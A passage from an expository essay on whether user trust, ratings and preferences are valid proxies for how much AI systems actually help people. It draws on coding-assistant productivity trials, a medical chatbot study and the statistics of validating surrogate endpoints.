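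*Show me the evidence* also reports puzzling negative correlations between trust and agreement within each of its three groups of participants, who saw different kinds of explanation (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). This is possible if some explanations greatly raised both trust and agreement for a whole group. But the differences between groups would have to account for, on average, more than half of the variation in trust and agreement. That is a lot to expect from a change of explanation, so the minus signs may be a mistake.

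Even a reliable link between trust and agreement wouldn't show that trusting people are better at judging advice. If an AI's yes-or-no advice is right 75% of the time, someone who follows 90% of it, regardless of whether it is right, will choose correctly 70% of the time. A sceptic who likewise follows 60% will choose correctly 55% of the time. If the AI is right only 40% of the time, the sceptic will do better, by 48% to 42%.

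Distrust can also lead people to check a system's claims. One participant in the fact-checking study said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". People who give a system a low trust score may therefore make better decisions, if they have evidence to consult and time to read it.

People's trust can depend on things unrelated to a system's performance. Raees and Papangelis note that someone may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, without assessing its advice. Akpinar and colleagues asked 69 readers with expertise in machine learning to rate research abstracts. The readers could not reliably tell which abstracts an AI model had written or edited, though they were confident they could. Their guesses still affected how clear and credible they found the abstracts.

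But trust does respond to errors in some settings. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) studied trust in an expert adviser whose work an AI system could correct. When the adviser's work contained errors, people trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use that adviser again. The presence of errors accounted for about 12% of the variation in general trust and 15% in willingness to return. Trust should fall when there are errors, though people can respond only to errors they know about.

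### Which coding assistants save time?

Programmers' preferences should be a relatively good way to judge AI systems, because programmers can run the code and see whether it works. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 243 programmers, most of them students. Each had 35 minutes to solve short coding tasks, either alone or with one of seven AI assistants. Some assistants suggested code as the programmer typed, and others answered questions in a chat window.

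The table covers the three models that the researchers tested in both forms. People without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task.

| Model | Change in time per task | Suggestions accepted | Chat replies from which people copied code | Helpfulness, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% | 5.09 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% | 4.19 |

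Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences don't correlate with their performance, but the mismatch comes from one model, CodeLlama-34b. It saved people nearly as much time as GPT-3.5, but they liked it least. GPT-3.5 came first on every measure in the table. GPT-4o, which the researchers tested only as a chat assistant, saved 60 seconds per task and got the highest helpfulness rating, 6.9.

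The evidence for the mismatch is also mixed. The two CodeLlama models' acceptance rates did not differ significantly. Only GPT-3.5 significantly reduced task time compared with no AI, and no assistant significantly increased the number of tasks people completed. But people chatting with CodeLlama-34b finished tasks 22.8% faster than people chatting with CodeLlama-7b (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 38.7%), so the 34b model was probably the more useful of the two.

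Participants' comments suggest why they disliked CodeLlama-34b. Its suggestions often had little to do with the code they had already written, or were in the wrong programming language. In chat, it took about 10 seconds to reply, twice as long as the other models, but the delay did not significantly affect participants' performance.

Measuring whether programmers kept the suggestions they accepted gave a better ranking. Programmers often accept a suggestion just to see how it looks in their code, then delete it, so Mozannar and colleagues checked whether accepted suggestions were still there, unchanged, after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b stayed unchanged more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, which matches the time savings. These models are now old, but programmers can still accept and then delete suggestions from newer ones.

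### Feeling faster and being faster

People can badly misjudge how much time an AI saves them, even though asking them seems more direct than counting what they accept. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) followed 16 developers through 246 real tasks on software they knew well. The developers listed their tasks, and the researchers, who worked at the AI evaluation organisation METR, then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

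Developers expected AI to reduce the time per task by 24%, and afterwards estimated a reduction of 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted reductions of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The measured times also came from developers' own records of each task. This suggests that they could report how long their work took, but not how long it would have taken otherwise. People who ask a chatbot for help face the same problem when asked whether it saved them time.

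The slowdown estimate is out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 others (METR, 2026).

| Trial and developers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original group | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

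METR thinks AI probably sped developers up by more than the second trial shows, because the developers and tasks that stood to gain most were often missing. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have put people off. METR therefore calls the result only very weak evidence of how much AI now helps.

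METR's more recent *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem of missing tasks by giving everyone the same one, making a program run faster. It randomly assigned people to use one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the experiment compared two AI models, it doesn't measure how much faster people work with AI than without it.

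People's own estimates are much higher than the results of the earlier trials. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported a median speed-up of three times but a median gain of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. Both answers could be sincere, because someone might use AI to build an interactive chart in one hour instead of ten, but the nine hours saved are worth little if they would never have built the chart by hand.

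METR did not measure these people's work, so the survey can't show how far they overestimated. It looked closely at the seven respondents who claimed the largest gains in value. In the two cases where it could see public results, it was confident that the respondents had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial, though knowing about it could have made them too cautious.

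Developers may also be right about their own work but wrong about the effect on their team. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms and found that AI tools increased coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry over into more finished software. When developers used AI agents, colleagues took longer to review code, and more of it needed revision. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes a similar pattern among 22,000 developers, in which individuals kept their gains but review time and bugs per developer grew several times faster. A survey of how fast developers feel they work would miss this, because the extra work often falls on someone else.

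### Ten medical scenarios

Someone using a chatbot to decide whether a headache is an emergency may have no record to check afterwards, unlike a programmer, who can look up how long a task took. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well 1,298 adults in the UK make decisions like this.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student suddenly getting a severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

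Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, as controls, whatever they would normally use at home. Most controls used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
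|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chooses the right level of care | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but people using them did so in less than 34.5%. The controls had 1.76 times the odds of doing so that chatbot users had. If a third of the chatbot users had succeeded, for example, about 47% of the controls would have. The controls and chatbot users did not differ significantly in choosing the right level of care. Participants in all groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

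Users did not always give the models all the relevant information. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they had the full scenario, but in an average of 68.6% in conversation. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them the user's first message left out important details. Users supplied more symptoms later in only 7 of these. One person playing a patient with gallstones did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The patient on warfarin could likewise ask what to take for a sore back without mentioning her blood thinner.

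The models sometimes made things worse. One gave too much weight to the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the patient's problem. Another recommended an Australian emergency number to a user in the UK. Two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in this scenario came from bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the first had said the headache came on suddenly, which a doctor would probably have asked about.

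The share fell even further after the model had mentioned a relevant condition, dropping by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the user's answer. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

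The scoring may exaggerate this loss, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list. That favours longer lists, and users named fewer conditions than the models had mentioned. But this can't explain why the controls did better. It also doesn't affect the results for level of care, where everyone chose a single option and chatbot users did no better than the controls.

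Bean and colleagues collected the data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. A newer model might ask about missing symptoms or make clear which of several conditions is most likely. Better medical knowledge alone might not help, since these models could already name a relevant condition in most cases.

Tests without people predicted poorly how well people would do when using the models. Even when a model scored above 80% on related medical exam questions, its users sometimes succeeded less than 20% of the time. Tests in which an AI model played the patient were also a poor substitute. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real users, and their scores did not show which scenarios real users would find hard.

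Participants' opinions were also a misleading guide to whether the chatbot had helped. GPT-4o users were more likely than the controls to say they would recommend AI models to friends and family for medical purposes, although they had done worse at naming conditions and no better at choosing care. Users of Llama 3 and Command R+ were no more likely than the controls to say they would recommend AI.

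People's confidence in their own answers was more informative, because it tended to be higher when they had chosen the right level of care. But this doesn't mean they could tell when the model was right. Two users described the chatbot as if it were a person when explaining their choices, and one said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another was more careful, and held back some symptoms to test whether the chatbot's suggestions fitted them.

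## How can a proxy be checked before it is relied on?

Researchers found the mismatches described so far by measuring both the proxy and what it was meant to stand for. An evaluator who plans to rely on the proxy alone needs to measure both first. Medical researchers have long faced this problem. Finding out whether a drug prevents deaths can take years, so they often measure something quicker, such as blood pressure, which they call a surrogate endpoint.

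### Extra heartbeats and deaths

People who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors hoped that drugs that suppress the extra beats would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this by randomly giving a drug or a placebo to patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress. According to Journal Watch, after an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

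Extra heartbeats were correlated with death, but this may have been because a damaged heart causes both. Suppressing the beats doesn't repair the heart, and the drugs had dangerous effects of their own. A surrogate is useful only if a treatment that improves it also improves the outcome. Similarly, people who understand a chatbot's answer may tend to rate it highly, but a developer could raise the ratings by adding a friendly opening, without helping anyone understand.

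Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, set a strict standard. Once researchers know how a patient's surrogate has changed, knowing which treatment the patient received should tell them nothing more about the patient's risk. In practice, researchers often check four conditions, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* lists for a study of multiple sclerosis:

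- The treatment improves the outcome.
- The treatment improves the surrogate.
- The surrogate and the outcome are correlated.
- After adjusting for the surrogate, the treatment has no significant effect on the outcome.

For chatbot ratings, the last condition means that people who give the same rating should understand equally well on average, whichever chatbot they used.

A guideline for medical trials, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, calls Prentice's criteria important in concept but of limited use in practice. One difficulty is that a study can easily meet the last condition because it is too small to detect the remaining effect. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* adds that the criteria don't account for causes shared by the surrogate and the outcome. Such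 causes can lead to the "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves a surrogate associated with better outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse.

### A better-rated chatbot that people understand less

In an invented example, 100 people read an answer from chatbot A and another 100 read one from chatbot B. Each person rates the chatbot's answer out of five stars and takes a comprehension test.

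| Rating | Readers of A | Passed the test | Readers of B | Passed the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 stars | 60 | 36 (60%) | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| 4 stars | 30 | 15 (50%) | 40 | 32 (80%) |
| 3 stars | 10 | 4 (40%) | 40 | 28 (70%) |
| Everyone | 100 (average 4.5 stars) | 55 (55%) | 100 (average 3.8 stars) | 78 (78%) |

For both chatbots, each extra star goes with a pass rate 10 points higher. Staff could therefore use ratings to find readers of A who needed help, starting with those who gave three stars. But if they used ratings to choose between the chatbots, they would pick A, which far fewer people understood. Checking Prentice's last condition reveals the problem, because 60% of A's five-star readers passed the test and 90% of B's did. A might have a warmer tone that raises everyone's rating. Guo and colleagues found a milder case in real data, where ratings helped predict how well individual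 readers understood a summary but did not show that people understood the human summaries better.

Ratings can track differences between people but not between the things those people rate, as with the anti-smoking adverts. Evaluators therefore have to test a proxy at the level where they will use it, whether they are judging single answers or comparing systems.

### Checking a proxy across many experiments

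*The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) developed a way to study both levels in medicine. Across patients, researchers measure how closely the surrogate follows the outcome. Across trials, they measure how closely a treatment's effect on the surrogate follows its effect on the outcome. Each trial supplies only one pair of effects, so the second measurement requires many trials. The usual summary is R², the share of the variation in effects on the outcome that the effects on the surrogate explain.

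*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, by Schultzberg (2026) of Spotify, applies this to AI products. It treats each product change, such as a new prompt or model, as a trial, and proves that a proxy can pass at either level while failing completely at the other.

Meta found a proxy useful for comparing product changes even though it was poor for individual cases. Measuring how a change affects unpaid bills takes more than 60 days, so staff used a model's early predictions. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026) report in *proxymate* that the predictions were very noisy for single cases. But across 27 comparisons from 22 experiments, the predicted effects explained 82% of the variation in the actual effects and had the right direction 23 times. (Meta altered the published figures somewhat for confidentiality.) Meta now uses the predictions to decide whether a change helps or harms, but waits for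 the real outcome when it needs the exact size of the effect.

*PROXIMA* (2026) describes a check of 200 Netflix experiments in which predictions from 14 days of data were consistent with 63-day outcomes 95% of the time. Launch decisions had a lower precision, 79%, so about one in five launches based on the early data would have been a mistake judged by the 63-day outcomes.

A low R² doesn't always mean that a proxy is bad, because small experiments measure both effects with error. Schultzberg gives the formula

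observed R² = true R² × reliability of proxy effects × reliability of outcome effects

where reliability is the share of the variation in measured effects that is real. If the true R² is 0.6 and the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, the observed R² is only 0.24. Researchers can correct for this if they know how noisy each experiment was.

Schultzberg tried the correction on 183 headline experiments from the website Upworthy. An AI judge rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome measured was clicks. Both measures were fairly reliable, at 0.93 and 0.74, but differences in clarity explained only about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks (corrected R² = 0.023). A publisher could not have used either measure in place of the other.

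Combining different kinds of change can create the opposite error. Suppose small changes in wording barely affect ratings or comprehension, while new models raise both a great deal. Ratings and comprehension will then be strongly correlated across all the changes, even if ratings can't be used to distinguish helpful changes in wording from harmful ones. Schultzberg constructs an example in which R² is zero within each of two kinds of change but 0.81 when they are combined.

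### Correcting a proxy with a small test

Even an imperfect proxy can make a small comprehension test more precise. The method, called prediction-powered inference, comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. Suppose a company has an AI judge score the clarity of 10,000 answers from 0 to 1, and the average is 0.80. It then picks another 200 answers at random and tests how well people understand them. On these, the judge's scores average 0.81 and comprehension averages 0.66, so the judge's scores are 0.15 too high. The corrected estimate of comprehension is

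0.80 − (0.81 − 0.66) = 0.65

The test alone would have given 0.66. The corrected estimate is slightly lower because the 200 tested answers happened to get slightly higher clarity scores than the rest.

With n tested answers and N others, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of (proxy − comprehension)/n + variance of proxy/N)

Because N is large, the margin depends mostly on how much the gap between proxy and comprehension varies from answer to answer. The correction removes any constant gap. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.30 for comprehension, 0.24 for the proxy and 0.18 for the gap, so the correlation between proxy and comprehension is 0.8. The estimate is then 0.65 ± 0.025, compared with 0.66 ± 0.042 from the test alone. Without the proxy, the company would need to test about 540 answers to get the same precision.

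This fits a rule of thumb in Chen, Guo and Li (2026), *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, that the share of tests saved is about the square of the correlation, here 64%. A correlation of 0.24, the average for people's judgements of their own understanding, would save only about 6%. With such a weak proxy, the basic formula does worse than the test alone, giving a margin of 0.047 in this example. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the proxy a weight, λ:

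estimate = 0.66 − λ × (0.81 − 0.80)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original correction, and setting it to 0 leaves out the proxy. The software calculates λ from the data, and with the weak proxy λ would be about 0.3.

The method assumes that the tested answers are typical of the rest. If the company tested only people who had clicked thumbs-up, the correction could be badly wrong. Darmon and colleagues describe such a problem in an estimate of how common scams were on a messaging platform. Experts had labelled accounts from a review queue, where suspicious accounts were far more common than on the platform as a whole. They judged 31.9% of these accounts to be scams, but reweighting the sample to resemble the whole platform reduced the estimate to 3.0%. Prediction-powered inference without the reweighting gave 10.7%. Even the 3.0% is uncertain, because it depends heavily on a small part of the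 sample.

The formula for the margin also treats each tested answer as independent. If 20 people are each tested on 10 answers, the true margin will probably be wider than the formula gives, because one careless reader affects 10 results.

The same approach works for comparing systems. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) tested it on six sets of machine translations, using human scores as the criterion. With one AI-based metric alone, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference between systems only about 30% of the time. Combining the metric with a small number of human scores brought this close to 95%, with narrower intervals than the human scores alone gave.

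A company has to measure the correction separately for each system. In the two-chatbot example, dividing the average stars by five gives 0.90 for A and 0.76 for B. These figures overstate A's pass rate by 0.35 and understate B's by 0.02, so applying A's correction to B would make B's estimate less accurate than leaving it uncorrected.

### How often AI evaluations justify their measures

AI researchers usually discuss these problems as questions of construct validity, which is how well a score supports claims about something that can't be measured directly, such as reasoning or understanding. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 tests of language models published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

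| Practice | Share of the 445 tests |
|---|---|
| Defined what the test measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with other tests of something similar | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

The 53.4% is based on a loose standard, because it includes papers that only suggested their design was closer to what users want. Nearly half the definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately in their judgements. Most of the tests measured what models can do, so the review doesn't show how often companies justify using votes or clicks as measures of understanding.

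Some companies now check their proxies much more carefully. Darmon and colleagues describe six uses of their method at Meta, which approved a proxy in four cases and rejected every candidate in the other two. But the proxies were meant to predict outcomes such as unpaid bills, sales and scams, and none concerned what users understood. Schultzberg similarly gives engagement and revenue as examples of outcomes that a proxy might predict. A company could therefore validate a proxy carefully and learn only that it predicts engagement.

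### A sequence for checking ratings

The evaluator should first state what decision the proxy will inform. For example, a hospital that wants to use star ratings to choose between chatbots for patients on warfarin needs to know whether the ratings put the chatbots in the right order.

The hospital should next choose its criterion, before it sees any ratings. It might use the share of patients who turn down a cold remedy containing ibuprofen. Some patients will turn it down whatever the chatbot tells them, but the share should be highest when the advice is right and patients can apply it.

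The hospital should then test answers that differ in both style and correctness. These results are invented:

| Answer | Average rating | Turned down the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Polished and right | 4.6 | 60% |
| Plain and right | 3.9 | 80% |
| Polished and wrong | 4.4 | 20% |
| Plain and wrong | 3.7 | 25% |

The full table shows that polish adds 0.7 to the rating and correctness only 0.2. If the hospital had tested only polished answers, ratings would have looked like a sound proxy, because the right answer would have had both the higher rating and the better result. Psychologists would say that the ratings lack discriminant validity, which means that a measure doesn't also follow something else. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes this along with convergent validity, which means that measures of the same thing agree.

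Raters also have to be equally accurate for each system. In an example based on Schultzberg's figures, 63% of an old chatbot's answers are good and 65% of a new one's are. An AI judge passes 5% of the bad answers from both. It passes 90% of the good answers from the old chatbot but only 87% from the new one, perhaps because the new one's style is unfamiliar. Overall, the judge passes 58.55% of the old answers and 58.30% of the new ones, so a real gain of 2 percentage points looks like a small loss. Judging more answers would make these estimates more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

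Four answers can show that a proxy is bad, but they are too few to establish that it is good. Darmon and colleagues consider checks across fewer than five settings unreliable and prefer at least 10. Finding no correlation can also be uninformative when the sample is small. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) used sets of 25 and 30 explanations, so it had a good chance of detecting a correlation only if it was 0.50 or more.

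The hospital should also check groups of patients separately, such as older people or those reading in a second language, because ratings may work for most patients and fail for some. It should choose the groups in advance, since testing 20 groups at the usual 5% threshold will produce, on average, one apparent failure by chance. Results may not carry over to groups it didn't test. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly applied the heartbeat trial's result to patients with other heart conditions.

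Finally, the hospital should repeat the check when the chatbot or its users change, and especially after a developer has trained the chatbot on the ratings. Retesting an unchanged system alongside the new one, as Chen, Zheng and Zhu did with votes, helps to show whether the users have changed. Schultzberg points out that a company that starts approving changes on the proxy alone stops collecting the outcomes that would reveal a problem. The company can fix this by picking some of the approved changes at random and testing them fully.

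### The objection from cost

Testing comprehension takes time and money, and a developer that releases a new version every few weeks may have little of either. Medical researchers face the same pressure. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming) describes the resources that full trials require as a strong incentive to look for a cheaper alternative.

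Random sampling reduces the work of checking a proxy, because a company with millions of conversations can learn a lot from 200 tests. Paying readers may cost only a few hundred dollars, though writing good questions for 200 different answers would cost more. Darmon and colleagues found that much of the work was assembling data with both the proxy and the outcome for the same cases. Once they had the data, they could run the whole check in a single run, and they recommend keeping the data for later checks.

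A proxy saves less than a company might hope. In Schultzberg's main example, the proxy has a fairly high R² of 0.6 and the company accepts a 10% risk that an approved change does not help. The proxy settles only 20% of decisions, with 14% of changes approved and 6% dropped, and the other 80% still need a live experiment. A company could reduce the extra cost by adding a few comprehension questions to the experiments it already runs.

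How much testing is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong choice would do. A few hundred tests may be excessive for a chatbot that suggests names for pets, but they are a small effort compared with the harm of giving thousands of patients on warfarin advice that they misread. A company that can't afford any tests can still report its ratings without presenting them as evidence of what people understood.
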